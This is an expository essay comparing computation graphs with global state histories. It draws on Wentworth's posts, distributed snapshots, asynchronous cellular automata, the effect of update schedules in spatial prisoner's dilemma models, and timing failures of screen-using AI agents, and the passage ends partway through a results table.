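| 2a, 1a, 2b, 1b | foo | 1 | bar |
| 2a, 2b, 1a, 1b | foo | 1 | bar |

Only one of the six orderings leaves the wrong word in the cache. The outcome depends on whether process 2 reads the field before or after process 1 overwrites it, and on which process writes to the cache last. These combine in four ways, each with its own dependency graph. The graph has an arrow from the overwrite to the read only if the overwrite comes first. Another arrow runs from the last cache write to the final word in the cache.

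So Lang was right that the graph in Wentworth's proof is not a causal model of the cache. Its arrows run from 1a to 1b and from 2a to 2b, and neither shows where process 2 gets the word it reads. Lang later added that he had probably misunderstood, and that Wentworth does intend a causal model with independent noise but "just doesn't propose how to do that." There are two ways to build such a model.

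The simpler option is to draw a separate graph for each run. Every value then depends only on its parents, as it should. This works well for finding out why a particular run went wrong. In the bad run, for example, changing the word that process 2 reads to "bar" also corrects the cache. But a graph of one run can't show what would have happened if process 2 had been slower, because the graph itself might have been different. It also doesn't give the probability of a bad run in advance.

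Alternatively, a modeller can keep one graph and add a variable s for the schedule, whose possible values are the six interleavings. The word that process 2 reads, R, and the final word in the cache, C, are then

$$R = \begin{cases} \text{bar} & \text{if 1a precedes 2a in } s \\ \text{foo} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad C = \begin{cases} R & \text{if 1b precedes 2b in } s \\ \text{bar} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

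If all six schedules are equally likely, the chance of a wrong word is 1/6. The schedule s has to be a common cause of both comparisons, because they are not independent. Dropping s and giving each equation its own independent random switch would be more in the spirit of local computation, but it would change the result. Each comparison comes out either way in half of the schedules, so independent switches would make the chance of a wrong word 1/4.

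This brings back a fact about the whole system that neither process has access to, which is close to what Wentworth wanted to avoid. Still, s is weaker than a clock because it only has to settle two comparisons, and a more detailed graph could replace it with local events such as network delays. As Lang suspected, s also complicates Markov blankets, because a blanket around process 2's steps has to include it.

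Maxwell Clarke, another commenter, prefers to leave reads and writes out of the theory of agents. He argues that physics at the lowest level has only causes and effects, and nothing like a memory with labeled fields, so the graph should consist of events. This means drawing a separate graph for each run. That works for describing what happened, but anyone designing a company or a computer also has to think about runs that haven't happened yet.

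The schedule is one case of a wider difficulty, *dynamic structure*, in which some variables determine how other parts of the graph connect. Wentworth once asked whether anyone had studied causal models of this kind, and said he had found almost nothing outside *probabilistic programming languages*, in which a modeller writes a random process as a program. Dynamic structure is everywhere in ordinary software, because every "if" creates it. The value of f(n) depends on the next call unless n is 0, so a fixed graph has to include an arrow for that dependence and a rule for when to ignore it. A modeller can always use a fixed graph of a general-purpose computer running the program, but its nodes would represent parts of the computer rather than parts of whatever the program describes.

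People who replied pointed him to *open-universe* models, which allow for uncertainty about which objects exist, and cautioned that writing down a model with dynamic structure is much easier than fitting it to data. In a notation Wentworth designed for his own research, a function call is an intervention. To get from f(3) to f(2), one copies the block and replaces the value of n. New blocks appear only when the calculation reaches them.

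### When no interleaving fits

The discussion so far has assumed that each run follows some interleaving, even if nobody knows which. In another comment on the post, Ramana Kumar points out that real computers can violate this assumption. Let X and Y be two locations in shared memory, both starting at 0. One program writes 1 to X and then reads Y. Another, running in parallel, writes 1 to Y and then reads X. On some computers, both programs can read 0.

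None of the six interleavings lets both programs read 0. In four of them, both writes come before both reads, so both programs read 1. In the other two, one program finishes before the other starts, so only the first to run reads 0. For both to read 0, the first program's read of Y would have to come before the second program's write to Y, which comes before the second program's read of X. That read would have to come before the first program's write to X, which comes before the first program's read of Y. The read of Y would then have to come before itself.

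Kumar argues that reads and writes are not indivisible operations. For example, a processor may put a new value in a small local queue and continue working before the value reaches shared memory. If we split each write into "issue" and "arrive", the loop disappears. Both programs issue their writes, both read the old zeros, and then both writes arrive. These six events fit on an ordinary timeline and form an acyclic graph.

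*Weak memory*, as programmers call this behavior, is a problem for global state-update models with indivisible writes as well as for computation graphs, and using smaller events solves it in both. Whether a graph has loops can therefore depend on what the modeller counts as one event. Lamport had given a similar warning in a footnote. The receipt of a message might mean a computer setting a bit to signal that the message has arrived, or running the program that handles it. The choice affects the ordering of events because a computer need not handle messages in the order they arrive.

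Smaller events would not remove every loop. Donald Hobson notes in a comment on the same post that the approach fails in a universe with closed timelike curves, which are paths through spacetime that return to their own past. An event on such a path could be one of its own causes. Lamport assumes that no event happens before itself, because a system in which one did would not seem physically meaningful.

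### Things that last

A node is a single event, but people and companies persist. A reader raised this problem in the discussion of *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), a later post by Wentworth about how far influence can spread through a network of random variables. The post's procedure updates some variables at each step, using the current values of their neighbors. Wentworth draws each step as a new layer of nodes, with arrows from one layer to the next. After T steps, groups of variables at least 2T links apart are independent given the starting values, because nothing besides those values has had time to affect both groups.

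If one of the variables is a person, Alice, each layer has its own Alice node, which depends mostly on the previous Alice node and a little on her neighbors. The reader objected that real structure changes from layer to layer. People move and get new neighbors, and new people are born. So the model needs a way to mark one node as a later version of another.

The obvious criteria for deciding whether two nodes represent the same agent at different times are too weak. A modeller could require the later node to have the same type as the earlier one, receive an arrow from it, and depend largely on its value. But Alice's newborn child would probably pass this test too. Identity tags on every node would exclude the child, but the modeller would have to know who is who before assigning them. Changing the model's level of detail doesn't obviously help either, because Alice is not made of the same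 lower-level variables from one moment to the next.

A global state does not solve the problem of identifying an agent over time. A modeller can reserve one entry in the state for Alice and call whatever is in that entry Alice, but this fails for a glider in the Game of Life, which is a pattern of several cells with no entry reserved for it. After four ticks, the glider has the same shape one cell further along the diagonal, and if it keeps going, it will eventually share no cells with its starting position.

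The better reply is that lasting things are patterns across many nodes, which someone has to find in the graph. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses gliders as a simple test of this kind of search, and compares the task to identifying a strawberry within a model of quantum field theory. This reply only partly answers the objection, because a theory of agents built on computation graphs still needs a criterion for when two parts of the graph belong to the same agent, and the arrows alone do not provide one.

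### Quantum physics

Wentworth's early case for computation graphs included the claim that the universe appears to be one enormous causal graph with symmetry, since the same physical laws apply everywhere. In the discussion that followed, a critic pointed out that quantum mechanics makes this claim hard to maintain.

In one two-player game, the players are far apart and cannot communicate. A referee gives each player a random bit, 0 or 1, and each replies with a bit. They win if their replies match, unless both received a 1, in which case they win if their replies differ. Before the game, the players can agree on any plan and share any random numbers. A causal graph of the game has an arrow from each player's question to that player's reply, and arrows from the shared preparation to both replies.

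No graph of that form lets them win more than three quarters of the time. Once the preparation is fixed, it determines each player's reply to each question. To win in every case, the first player's reply to 0 would have to match both of the second player's replies, so those two would be equal. The first player's reply to 1 would have to match one of them and differ from the other, which is impossible, so the players must lose in at least one of the four cases. But players who share pairs of entangled particles and choose their measurements well can win about 85 percent of the time. This violates *Bell's inequality*, the general limit on what such graphs allow, and physicists have confirmed such violations in experiments. A modeller could make the graph fit these results by adding an arrow from one player's question to the other player's reply, but that arrow would represent a faster-than-light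 influence.

Wentworth replied that the result rules out a graph whose nodes are particles and measurements, but that the nodes could be something else. Physicists describe a quantum system with a *wavefunction*, which changes according to a definite equation when nobody measures the system. If the nodes are successive states of the whole wavefunction, the graph is an ordinary causal model. The critic answered that such a graph is a single chain, in which each complete state leads to the next, and that it no longer represents things as made of parts, which was the reason for using graphs. Such a chain is in effect a global state-update model.

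Wentworth maintained that the wavefunction has internal structure that could serve as parts, although these would not line up neatly with objects in space. He considers the relation between such low-level parts and everyday objects a central problem for any theory of embedded agents. His physical claim therefore remains a hope that someone will find the right parts. *Quantum causal graphs* represent entanglement directly, but they are a different mathematical object, and the rules for structural equations do not carry over to them unchanged.

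The critic agreed that ordinary causal graphs are useful approximations. Cashiers and databases win the referee's game no more than three quarters of the time, so the approximation is very good for them.

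## Translating between graphs and state histories

A computation graph contains no global states, but it determines which ones are possible. Suppose the cashier makes two sales, c1 and then c2, while the marketing editor makes two changes to an ad, e1 and then e2, and neither hears from the other. Anyone who stops the day partway through will find some of these events finished and others not. The finished events can't be just any set, because c2 can't be finished before c1. A *cut* is a set of events that contains everything its members depend on:

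$$x \in C \ \text{ and } \ y \to x \quad \Longrightarrow \quad y \in C.$$

So {c1, e1} is a cut and {c2, e1} is not.

### From a graph to its state histories

The modeller turns a cut into a global state by taking the latest value each part has produced within the cut and adding any messages sent but not yet received. The state depends only on the cut as long as the graph includes every influence on every event. The cache example fails this condition because, after steps 1a and 2a, process 2 has read either "bar" or "foo", depending on which came first.

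If C and D are cuts, so are their union and their intersection. An event in the union belongs to C or D, and whichever cut contains it also contains everything it depends on. An event in the intersection belongs to both, and so does everything it depends on. The cuts therefore form a *lattice*, in which any two cuts have a smallest cut containing both and a largest cut contained in both. For the cashier and the editor, the lattice is a 3 × 3 grid, with the number of finished sales along one side and the number of finished edits along the other.

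An interleaving is a path through the lattice that starts at the empty cut and adds one event at a time until the cut includes every event. The states at the cuts along the path form one state history. The 3 × 3 grid has six such paths, which begin and end in the same states but differ in between. A clock that lets both employees act on the same tick also allows diagonal moves, which raises the number of histories to 13.

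For k independent processes, where process i has n_i steps and N is the total number of steps,

$$\text{cuts} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} (n_i + 1), \qquad \text{interleavings} = \frac{N!}{n_1!\, n_2! \cdots n_k!}.$$

The formula for cuts holds because each process can have finished any number of its steps from 0 to n_i. For interleavings, we count all orders of the N events and divide by the number of ways to rearrange the steps within each process.

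| Processes | Steps in each | Events | Cuts | Interleavings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 125 | 34,650 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | about 26 billion | about 2 × 10⁹² |

Communication lowers these numbers. If the cashier has to read the editor's first change before making the second sale, {c1, c2} is no longer a cut, which leaves 8 cuts and 5 interleavings. Graphs with many messages have no comparably simple formula, and counting their interleavings exactly is computationally hard.

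### Recording a state that never occurred

No part of such a system can observe a whole cut directly. Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, consider processes that share neither clocks nor memory, each of which can record only its own state and the messages it sends and receives. They compare the problem to photographers piecing together a picture of a sky full of migrating birds. Badly timed recordings can combine into a state that could not have occurred. Suppose two processes pass a single token back and forth. If one process records its state before sending the token, and the channel is recorded while the token is in transit, the combined state contains two tokens. If the channel is recorded before the token is sent and the process afterward, the combined state contains none.

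Their solution uses a message called a marker and assumes every channel delivers messages in order. A process that records its state sends a marker along each outgoing channel before sending anything else. If a process receives a marker before recording its state, it records its state immediately and records the channel the marker came on as empty. If it has already recorded its state, it records that channel as containing the messages that arrived on it after the process recorded its state and before the marker. The system's ordinary work continues throughout.

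The snapshot can record a state that never occurred. In one of their examples, process p sends a message, process q sends a message, and p then receives q's message. Suppose p records its state at the start and its marker reaches q only after all three events. The snapshot then shows that q has sent its message and p has done nothing, but in the actual run p sent first. The three events have five possible cuts, and the snapshot recorded the only one that the run did not pass through.

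Chandy and Lamport prove that the recorded state occurs in some reordering of the run's events, between the states where recording began and ended. They call an event *prerecording* if it happens before its own process records its state, and *postrecording* otherwise. When a postrecording event comes immediately before a prerecording one, the two belong to different processes and no message links them, so swapping them doesn't change the state after both. Repeated swaps put all the prerecording events first, and the state after the last of them is the recorded state.

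This makes the snapshot reliable for any condition that is permanent once it arises, such as a deadlock, in which processes wait for one another forever. If the snapshot shows a deadlock, the system is deadlocked when the recording ends. If it doesn't, the system was not deadlocked when the recording began. For a temporary condition, such as the cashier and the editor both being at lunch, a snapshot shows only that it could have happened. Blanton (2026), in lecture slides on distributed systems, adds that a deterministic system restarted from a snapshot should reach the same result as the original run. This holds only if the result does not depend on the order in which messages arrive.

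### Interleavings and reference frames

Choosing an interleaving resembles choosing a reference frame in special relativity. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested treating each processor as a path through spacetime that sends and receives signals. Suppose the cashier makes a sale, and a far-off editor then saves an ad after half the time light would need to travel between them. For an observer travelling from the store towards the editor at more than half the speed of light, the ad comes first. The events that have happened so far according to one observer form a cut, and as time passes the observer follows one path through the lattice.

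However, reference frames allow far fewer orders than there are interleavings. Three events that lie along a line and are simultaneous for one observer have six interleavings. An observer who puts them in sequence will order them from one end of the line to the other, in either direction, so only two of the six orders occur.

Changing the frame only redescribes a single run, so it can't alter any result. Changing the interleaving can't alter the result either if the graph includes every dependency in that run. But if the graph includes only the dependencies that the programs guarantee, as in Wentworth's cache example, another interleaving may be a different run with a different outcome.

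### From an update rule to a graph

To convert an update rule into a graph, a modeller *unrolls* it by drawing one node for each variable at each tick. Each node receives arrows from the previous tick's variables that its rule uses, so the graph has no loops.

Take the store manager who orders as many jackets each morning as have gone since her last count, while customers buy three a day. If r is the number of jackets on the rail and m the number she remembers, she orders m − r, so

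$$r_{t+1} = r_t + (m_t - r_t) - 3 = m_t - 3, \qquad m_{t+1} = r_t.$$

Her order cancels out the current stock, so only two arrows remain per day, one from her memory to the next day's stock and one from the stock to her next day's memory. Over several days, these arrows form two separate chains. Monday's stock affects Tuesday's memory and Wednesday's stock, but not Tuesday's stock. The state history (5, 7), (4, 5), (2, 4) contains both chains, but a reader couldn't tell from the states alone that they are separate.

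Whether the current stock and the next day's stock are separate in the graph depends on the choice of variables. If the modeller gives the order its own node, the current stock has arrows to both the order and the next day's stock, and its direct influence on the next day's stock cancels its influence through the order. The modeller can then represent a failed delivery by setting the order to 0, which isn't possible in the smaller graph because it has no order node.

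The modeller could also describe the same states by the sum s = r + m and the difference d = m − r. The rule then becomes

$$s_{t+1} = s_t - 3, \qquad d_{t+1} = 3 - d_t,$$

and each variable depends only on its own past. Both graphs reproduce the same state histories, but they disagree about which changes are local. If a thief takes a jacket overnight, r changes and m doesn't, while s and d both change.

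### Where the variables come from

Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, approaches this problem by starting from a set of states X with no variables at all. An action a is a transformation of X, such as a robot arm placing a domino on a table. A process then turns the resulting state into an outcome in another set, Y. In Cohen's example, the process consists of pushing one domino and waiting for everything to fall. The outcome of an action is therefore

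$$\mathrm{outcome}^{a} = \mathrm{proc} \circ \mathrm{do}(a),$$

where the action comes first and the process second.

Cohen waits until this point to divide the outcome into variables, such as the final position of each domino. Causation requires more than being able to work out one variable from another, because if the robot sets up the whole table exactly, only one outcome is possible and every variable can be worked out from every other. Cohen reserves *mechanism* for a relationship that still holds after many further actions. For example, if domino 5 stands right behind domino 4, the final position of domino 4 determines that of domino 5. This still holds if the robot removes domino 2 or puts a barrier after domino 7, but not if it puts a barrier between 4 and 5.

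The barrier between 4 and 5 is a *surgical intervention* because it replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. The theft from the store is surgical if the variables are r and m, but not if they are s and d. The right variables therefore depend partly on what people can do to the system, which a list of its states doesn't include.

Cohen shows that this framework can reproduce any structural causal model. The state contains the noise values and the current mechanism for each variable, and an intervention overwrites one of those mechanisms. A single graph can't always reproduce a model in this framework, however. For example, pushing the dominoes from the other end reverses many of the arrows, so no single graph describes everything the robot can do with them. Cohen also treats variables as part of the agent's model rather than as features of the system itself. The framework leaves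 out actions taken while the process is running, such as catching a domino as it falls.

An unrolled graph grows with every tick, so modellers often compress it. Ånestrand (2024), in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, considers a program that repeatedly chooses among several options and learns which ones give the highest rewards. The unrolled graph has four nodes per tick: the action, the reward, the program's policy, and the rule that sets the chances of each reward. Each new policy depends on the previous policy, action and reward. The compressed diagram has one copy of each node and an arrow directly from the reward rule to the policy, because a program that has finished learning has a policy suited to its rewards. That arrow replaces many ticks of trial and error, so the diagram can't show what would happen if the rewards changed halfway through the learning.

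### Keeping ticks without a shared clock

The parts of a system can behave as if they all updated at the same time even when they share no clock. Suppose two stores start with prices of 20 and 25 dollars, and every day each changes its price to what the other charged the day before. With a shared clock, they swap prices forever. Without one, the first store might change its price to 25 before the second store looks, and both would then stay at 25.

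Nakamura published a solution in 1974, and according to Hayes, Janes and Moore, in *Life Won’t Wait!*, Toffoli and Nehaniv later arrived at it independently. Each part stores its current value, its previous value and a count of its updates, and follows two rules:

- Wait if any neighbor is behind.
- If a neighbor is one update ahead, use that neighbor's previous value.

In the example, the first store changes its price to 25, records its old price of 20, and sets its count to 1. It must now wait for the second store, whose count is still 0. When the second store updates, it finds that the first store's count is ahead and copies the old price of 20, as it would with a shared clock.

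The count only has to cycle through 0, 1 and 2, because a neighbor is always one update behind, at the same update or one ahead. A part with q possible values therefore needs 3q² states. *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* compares the parts to a line of marching soldiers who each want to stay within one step of their neighbors.

*Asynchronous Automata Networks Can Emulate Any Synchronous Automata Network* (Nehaniv, 2004) proves that a construction of this kind works for any network in which each part has finitely many neighbors, even if the parts update in random order. Baruch Awerbuch solved a similar problem in 1985 for computers that exchange messages. In his simplest scheme, each computer tells its neighbors when the messages it sent in the current round have arrived, and starts the next round once all its neighbors have told it the same. This adds a few messages per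 link in every round.

Tick n of the original system corresponds to the cut containing the first n updates of every part. As *Deterministic computations whose history is independent of the order of asynchronous updating* explains, the state at that cut typically never appears at any moment of the asynchronous run. The emulated tick is like a snapshot in this respect. Neighbors stay within one update of each other, but parts a thousand links apart can differ by a thousand updates.

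Later constructions need fewer states. *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014) credits Lee, Peper and colleagues with a version that uses q² + 2q states, although each cell needs three updates per tick. *Universality Frontier for Asynchronous Cellular Automata* (Baburin, Cook and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number to 4q, or 3q for cells in a single line. For q = 100, the number of states per cell falls from 30,000 to 10,200 and then to 400 or 300.

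Baburin and colleagues achieve this by alternating cells that store values with cells that add up their neighbors' values. A storing cell can subtract its own value from such a sum to find the value on the other side. Timers make neighbors take turns, so no cell needs to keep its previous value. The linear memory overhead they report refers to the number of states per cell. On a two-dimensional grid, their construction uses four cells for each original one. When q is 100, those four cells need about 35 bits in total, while Nakamura's single cell needs about 15.

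The emulation also takes extra time, because a part that has to wait does nothing on its turn. For parts that update in random order, Hayes and colleagues prove upper limits on the slowdown that depend only on the largest number of neighbors any part has, not on the size of the network.

Golze gave the asynchronous grid one more spatial dimension than the original instead of using a counter. The grid is essentially a physical version of the unrolled graph. It stores the states at successive ticks side by side, so an observer can read the state at one tick as a line of cells.

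All of these methods require neighbors to communicate in both directions. Baburin and colleagues prove that if each cell can read only the cell to its left, an asynchronous line of cells cannot reproduce every synchronous one under all update schedules. A cell that can't read its right-hand neighbor can't wait for it to catch up. It is an open question whether such a line could do better when the cells update at random.

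### Clocks that nearly agree

Most real systems fall between having a perfect shared clock and having no clock. Each part has its own clock, which stays within a known error ε of the true time. Two such clocks can differ by at most 2ε, so if the local times of two events are more than 2ε apart, the event with the earlier local time happened first.

Suppose the cashier's sales are stamped 9:00 and 9:10 and the editor's changes 9:05 and 9:15. If each clock can be wrong by up to two minutes, only one interleaving is possible. If the error can be three minutes, five are possible, because the first sale and the last edit are the only sale and edit whose order is certain. If the error can be eight minutes, all six are possible, and the clocks give no information about the order of sales relative to edits. The global state-update model corresponds to the first case and the computation graph to the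 last.

Koll and Abbas (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock*, use this approach for systems such as drone fleets and electrical grids. An engineer who wants to know whether all the drones were ever low on power at the same time might write that condition as if there were one clock. The monitor accounts for every way of aligning the local clocks within the permitted error, and returns all the global moments at which the condition could have been true.

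Two conditions may each hold under some alignment of the clocks even though no single alignment satisfies both. Similarly, in Chandy and Lamport's example, either process could have been the only one to have sent a message, but no single run includes both of those states. To avoid tracking every alignment, Koll and Abbas restrict how users of their monitor can combine conditions.

They tested the monitor on six-second recordings with clock errors of up to 0.05 seconds. It finished within six seconds for up to 57 agents when checking whether all their signals were positive at once, but only for up to 9 or 6 agents when the conditions covered periods of time. To reduce computation, the program overestimates the set of possible moments, so it may report some that were impossible but will not miss any that were possible.

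### What a translation adds or leaves out

In a finite graph, one event depends on another exactly when it comes later in every interleaving, so a modeller who has all the interleavings can recover the graph's partial order, though not its arrows. A single state history provides less information, because it doesn't show which parts of its order the dependencies required.

Unrolling an update rule into a graph loses the timing unless each node is labeled with its tick number. Without those numbers, the manager's two chains have no fixed alignment, so a graph of the store determines how each value arose but not which stock level goes with which memory on a given day.

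For finite systems, the models differ less in what they can express than in what the modeller must add. A state history needs an order for unrelated events, and a graph needs the system to be divided into variables. If a claim about an agent changes when the modeller picks another interleaving of the same graph, the claim is about the order the modeller added.

Infinite systems are harder to translate. On an infinite grid, one tick of the Game of Life updates infinitely many cells, so a sequence that updates them one at a time never completes the first tick.

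## When the update schedule changes the result

Two cells each hold a 0 or a 1, and each follows the rule "copy the other cell". What happens from (0, 1) depends on the *update schedule*, the rule for which parts update when. If both cells update together, they swap values forever. If they take turns, they settle after one step, at (1, 1) if the left cell goes first and at (0, 0) if the right cell does.

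The resting states do not depend on the schedule. At (1, 1), neither cell would change if updated, so it doesn't matter which one updates. In any system, a state in which no part would change is permanent under every schedule. The schedule affects only whether the system reaches a resting state, and which one.

Endless swapping also requires the two cells to always update at the same time. Suppose each cell updates with probability α at each tick, independently of the other. The cells swap forever only when α is 1. For any α between 0 and 1, they settle as soon as exactly one of them updates, which takes 1/(2α(1 − α)) ticks on average. That is 2 ticks when α is 0.5 and about 50 when α is 0.99.

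### Rules for which the order cannot matter

Peter Gács gives a test for schedules that make no difference in *Deterministic computations whose history is independent of the order of asynchronous updating*. Take any state and any two neighboring cells that would both change if they updated. If updating them in either order always gives the same result as updating them together, the rule is *commutative*. Gács proves that a rule is commutative exactly when it has two other properties:

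- It is *monotonic*: when a cell is due to change, updating other cells never cancels that change.
- It has *invariant histories*: the sequence of different values that each cell goes through depends only on the starting state, although some schedules may take a cell further along its sequence than others.

The copying cells are not monotonic, because once the left cell has copied the right one, the right cell has nothing left to change. They do have invariant histories, but only because a cell with two possible values must alternate between them whenever it changes. Invariant histories alone are therefore a weak guarantee, since one schedule can stop a cell after a single change while another keeps it changing forever.

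The spread of a rumor through a company is commutative if everyone who works next to someone who has heard it hears it too and never forgets it. Telling one employee never prevents another from hearing. As long as the schedule keeps giving each person a turn, everyone connected to the source eventually hears the rumor, so a modeller can leave the order of updates unspecified without losing information about the outcome.

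The test is easy to carry out because, for a line of cells that each read their two immediate neighbors, it involves only patterns of four cells, of which there are 16 if each cell has two values. By contrast, Gács proves that no algorithm can determine, for every rule on a line of cells, whether the rule has invariant histories. His proof uses a cell whose final state depends on whether its neighbor shows a 0 or a 1 when the cell updates. The neighbor is part of a simulated computer and shows a 1 only if the computer's program halts. The schedule can therefore affect the cell only if the program halts, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

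Local counters, which let a system without a shared clock emulate one with a clock, make any rule commutative. Without them, familiar patterns can depend on the clock. In Conway's Game of Life, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbors are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. A row of three cells that are on, called a blinker, alternates between a horizontal and a vertical line. At each flip, the two cells at the ends of the line must turn off at the same time as the cells on the middle cell's other two sides turn on.

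If a blinker's cells update one at a time and an end cell goes first, the two remaining cells have too few neighbors and the pattern dies. If one end cell turns off and one side cell turns on in the same tick, they leave an L shape, which becomes a permanent 2 × 2 block. When each cell updates with probability 0.99 per tick, a blinker keeps its normal oscillation for only about 25 ticks on average. A glider is just as fragile because it also needs four coordinated changes per tick. The block survives under every schedule. Anyone who uses gliders to model lasting agents is therefore relying on all cells updating at the same time.

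### Cooperation on a grid

The longest argument about update schedules concerns a claim about social behavior. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a 1992 model in which Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players on a square grid. Each player either always cooperated or always defected. In every round, each played a prisoner's dilemma with its eight neighbors and with itself, and added up the payoffs. Against a cooperator, a cooperator earned 1 and a defector earned b, a number between 1 and 2. Neither earned anything against a defector. Every player then simultaneously copied the highest scorer among itself and its neighbors.

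Defectors take over when everyone plays against everyone, but on the grid, cooperators and defectors both persisted in constantly changing patterns. With b at 1.85, the share of cooperators fluctuated around 0.318 for most starting arrangements. The online textbook *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid* starts from this result to test how robust such models are.

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance repeated Nowak and May's experiment with a different update schedule. They started with one defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators. When all players updated together, they got the same symmetrical pattern as Nowak and May. When at most one player updated at a time, with scores recalculated continuously, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. Under this second schedule, defection took over whenever the starting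 grid contained at least one defector.

The scores help explain why. Suppose b is 1.85 and a straight line separates a large area of cooperators from a large area of defectors. A defector on the line touches three cooperators and scores 5.55. A cooperator on the line touches five other cooperators and also plays itself, so it scores 6. Each defector on the line will therefore switch to cooperating when it updates. If they all switch together, the line moves one row into the defectors' area and stays straight.

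If only one defector switches, the defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating neighbors and score 7.40. Their highest-scoring cooperating neighbor scores 7, so they no longer switch. The new cooperator is also next to these defectors, so it goes back to defecting at its next turn unless something else nearby has changed. Updating one player has stopped its neighbors from switching, so the rule is not monotonic.

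A defector at the corner of a square block touches five cooperators and scores 9.25, while no cooperator can score more than 9. The cooperators next to it will therefore switch under either schedule, which lets defectors advance from corners. But cooperators can advance along a straight edge only if the whole edge updates at once.

Corner defectors win when 5b > 9, and cooperators win along straight edges when 3b < 6. Both conditions hold when b is between 1.8 and 2. Citing the reply to Huberman and Glance, Saif and Gade (2009) report in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* that this is the range where the two schedules lead to different long-run outcomes.

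Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation* (1994). They varied the payoffs, the update schedule and the amount of chance in how players imitate each other, and found that cooperators survive one-at-a-time updating under many conditions. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez note in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) that Huberman and Glance had tested only one value of b. The general claim that neighborhoods can sustain cooperation therefore holds without synchronous updating, but the patterns at high values of b disappear, along with the constant share of cooperators that goes with them.

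Nowak and colleagues also argued that a clock is often realistic, because many organisms interact during one phase and reproduce in the next. Huberman and Glance had already accepted that seasons can synchronize reproduction. A model of annual plants should probably include this schedule, since it is a fact about the organisms. A shared schedule is much harder to defend in a model of employees who pick up habits from colleagues at irregular times.

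Old scores may account for part of the effect. When Huberman and Glance updated players one at a time but based each decision on delayed scores, cooperation rose with the length of the delay. Players who all update together also act on scores that are going out of date, because their neighbors are changing at the same moment. A computation graph can represent a delay without a clock, using an arrow from a neighbor's earlier score instead of its latest one.

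### Between all at once and one at a time

Real populations rarely match either extreme, so Saif and Gade let each player update with probability p at each step. They set b to 1.83 and started with 70 percent cooperators. Cooperators died out unless at least about 90 percent of players updated together. Just below that threshold, they survived for a very long time before collapsing. At the threshold, the long-run share of cooperators jumped from zero rather than rising gradually.

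Cooperation at this payoff therefore persists despite some timing failures, unlike the swapping of the two copying cells. But someone who stopped the simulation too early could easily mistake the slow collapse for survival.

The direction of the effect also depends on how players imitate each other. Grilo and Correia (2007), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, ran a model with 6,400 agents on an 80 × 80 grid. They varied the *synchrony rate*, the probability that an agent is active at a given step, from 1 down to 0.1, and averaged 30 runs for each combination of settings. An active agent chose to cooperate with probability

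$$p_C = \frac{\sum_l s_l\, G_l^m}{\sum_l G_l^m},$$

where the sums cover the agent and its neighbors, G_l is the average payoff of agent l, and s_l is 1 if that agent cooperates and 0 if it defects. The exponent m sets how strictly agents follow success. An agent with twice the payoff of another gets twice the weight if m is 1, and 1,024 times the weight if m is 10.

When agents strictly copied the best performer, cooperation generally fell as the synchrony rate fell, but when imitation was noisy, it rose. After Grilo and Correia replaced the grid's links with random ones, lowering the synchrony rate reduced cooperation in only one of the combinations they tried. Huberman and Glance were therefore right that the update schedule can determine the result, but synchronous updating does not generally favor cooperation.

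Testing only the two extremes can hide an effect. With m at 8 and b at 1.35, the share of cooperators differed by only 0.022 between synchrony rates of 1 and 0.1, but by 0.231 between rates of 1 and 0.5. Grilo and Correia consider one-at-a-time updating as artificial as perfectly synchronous updating, because interactions take time and several can be under way at once. Their argument fits the computation graph well, since the graph need not order two overlapping interactions.

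A shared time step can coordinate players as an agreement would, and a model without a grid shows this most directly. In *Distinguishing the opponents in the prisoner dilemma in well-mixed populations* (2010), each player can cooperate with one opponent and defect against another, and half of all choices are cooperative at the start. Cooperation eventually takes over when players update simultaneously, but when they update one at a time, it falls to the share of pairs who cooperated with each other from the start, which is about a quarter if the first choices are independent.

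In the clocked model, two players who defect against each other can start cooperating only by switching on the same tick, which they can do by coincidence. Two real rivals would normally need a signal or an agreement to switch together, and a graph of their decisions would have to include that signal or agreement as an event on which both decisions depend.

Readers often can't check how much a published result depends on its update schedule. *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* notes that authors often use asynchronous updating without mentioning it.

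### When the environment does not wait

Turn-taking between an agent and its environment is also a schedule. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, measured what happens to software agents when the environment keeps changing. The agents use AI models to look at a screen and then click or type. In most of the benchmarks the paper compares, an agent loses nothing by acting late.

Each task ran under three conditions. In Paused, the screen waits for the agent. In Live, it keeps changing. In Replay, the agent sees the same changes at the same times as in Live, but its response stays valid until it acts. If an agent succeeds in Replay but fails in Live, it must have failed because the task moved on before it acted, not because the changing images confused it. Each experiment used 100 random seeds, and agents had to pass a Paused test before the timing studies.

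In one task, a notification disappears after 4 seconds. An agent built on the model Qwen3.8-27B took 5.3 seconds to respond, so it clicked the notification in every Paused and Replay trial but in no Live trial. In two other tasks, the agent met the deadline but still failed every Live trial, though it succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial. One of these tasks is to click a drifting balloon, and the other is to buy or sell according to a signal that reverses after 2 seconds.

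Chen and Wang explain these failures with four events: a change in the environment, the arrival of an observation, the moment the agent commits to an action, and the moment the application receives it. Suppose the trading signal turns from buy to sell. If it reverses before the agent commits to a buy order, the order is already wrong at commitment. If it reverses between commitment and receipt, the order was right when the agent committed to it but is wrong when the application receives it. If it reverses after receipt, the order was right. The agent's steps can be identical in all three cases, with only the timing of the reversal differing.

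Looking again before acting can make things worse. Chen and Wang compared three policies on the balloon task, again with Qwen3.8-27B. The agent could keep its original click, restart the model with a new screenshot, or update only the position of the pending click. The table gives the number of successes in 100 trials.

| Movement of the balloon | Keep the click | Restart the model | Update the position |
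|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
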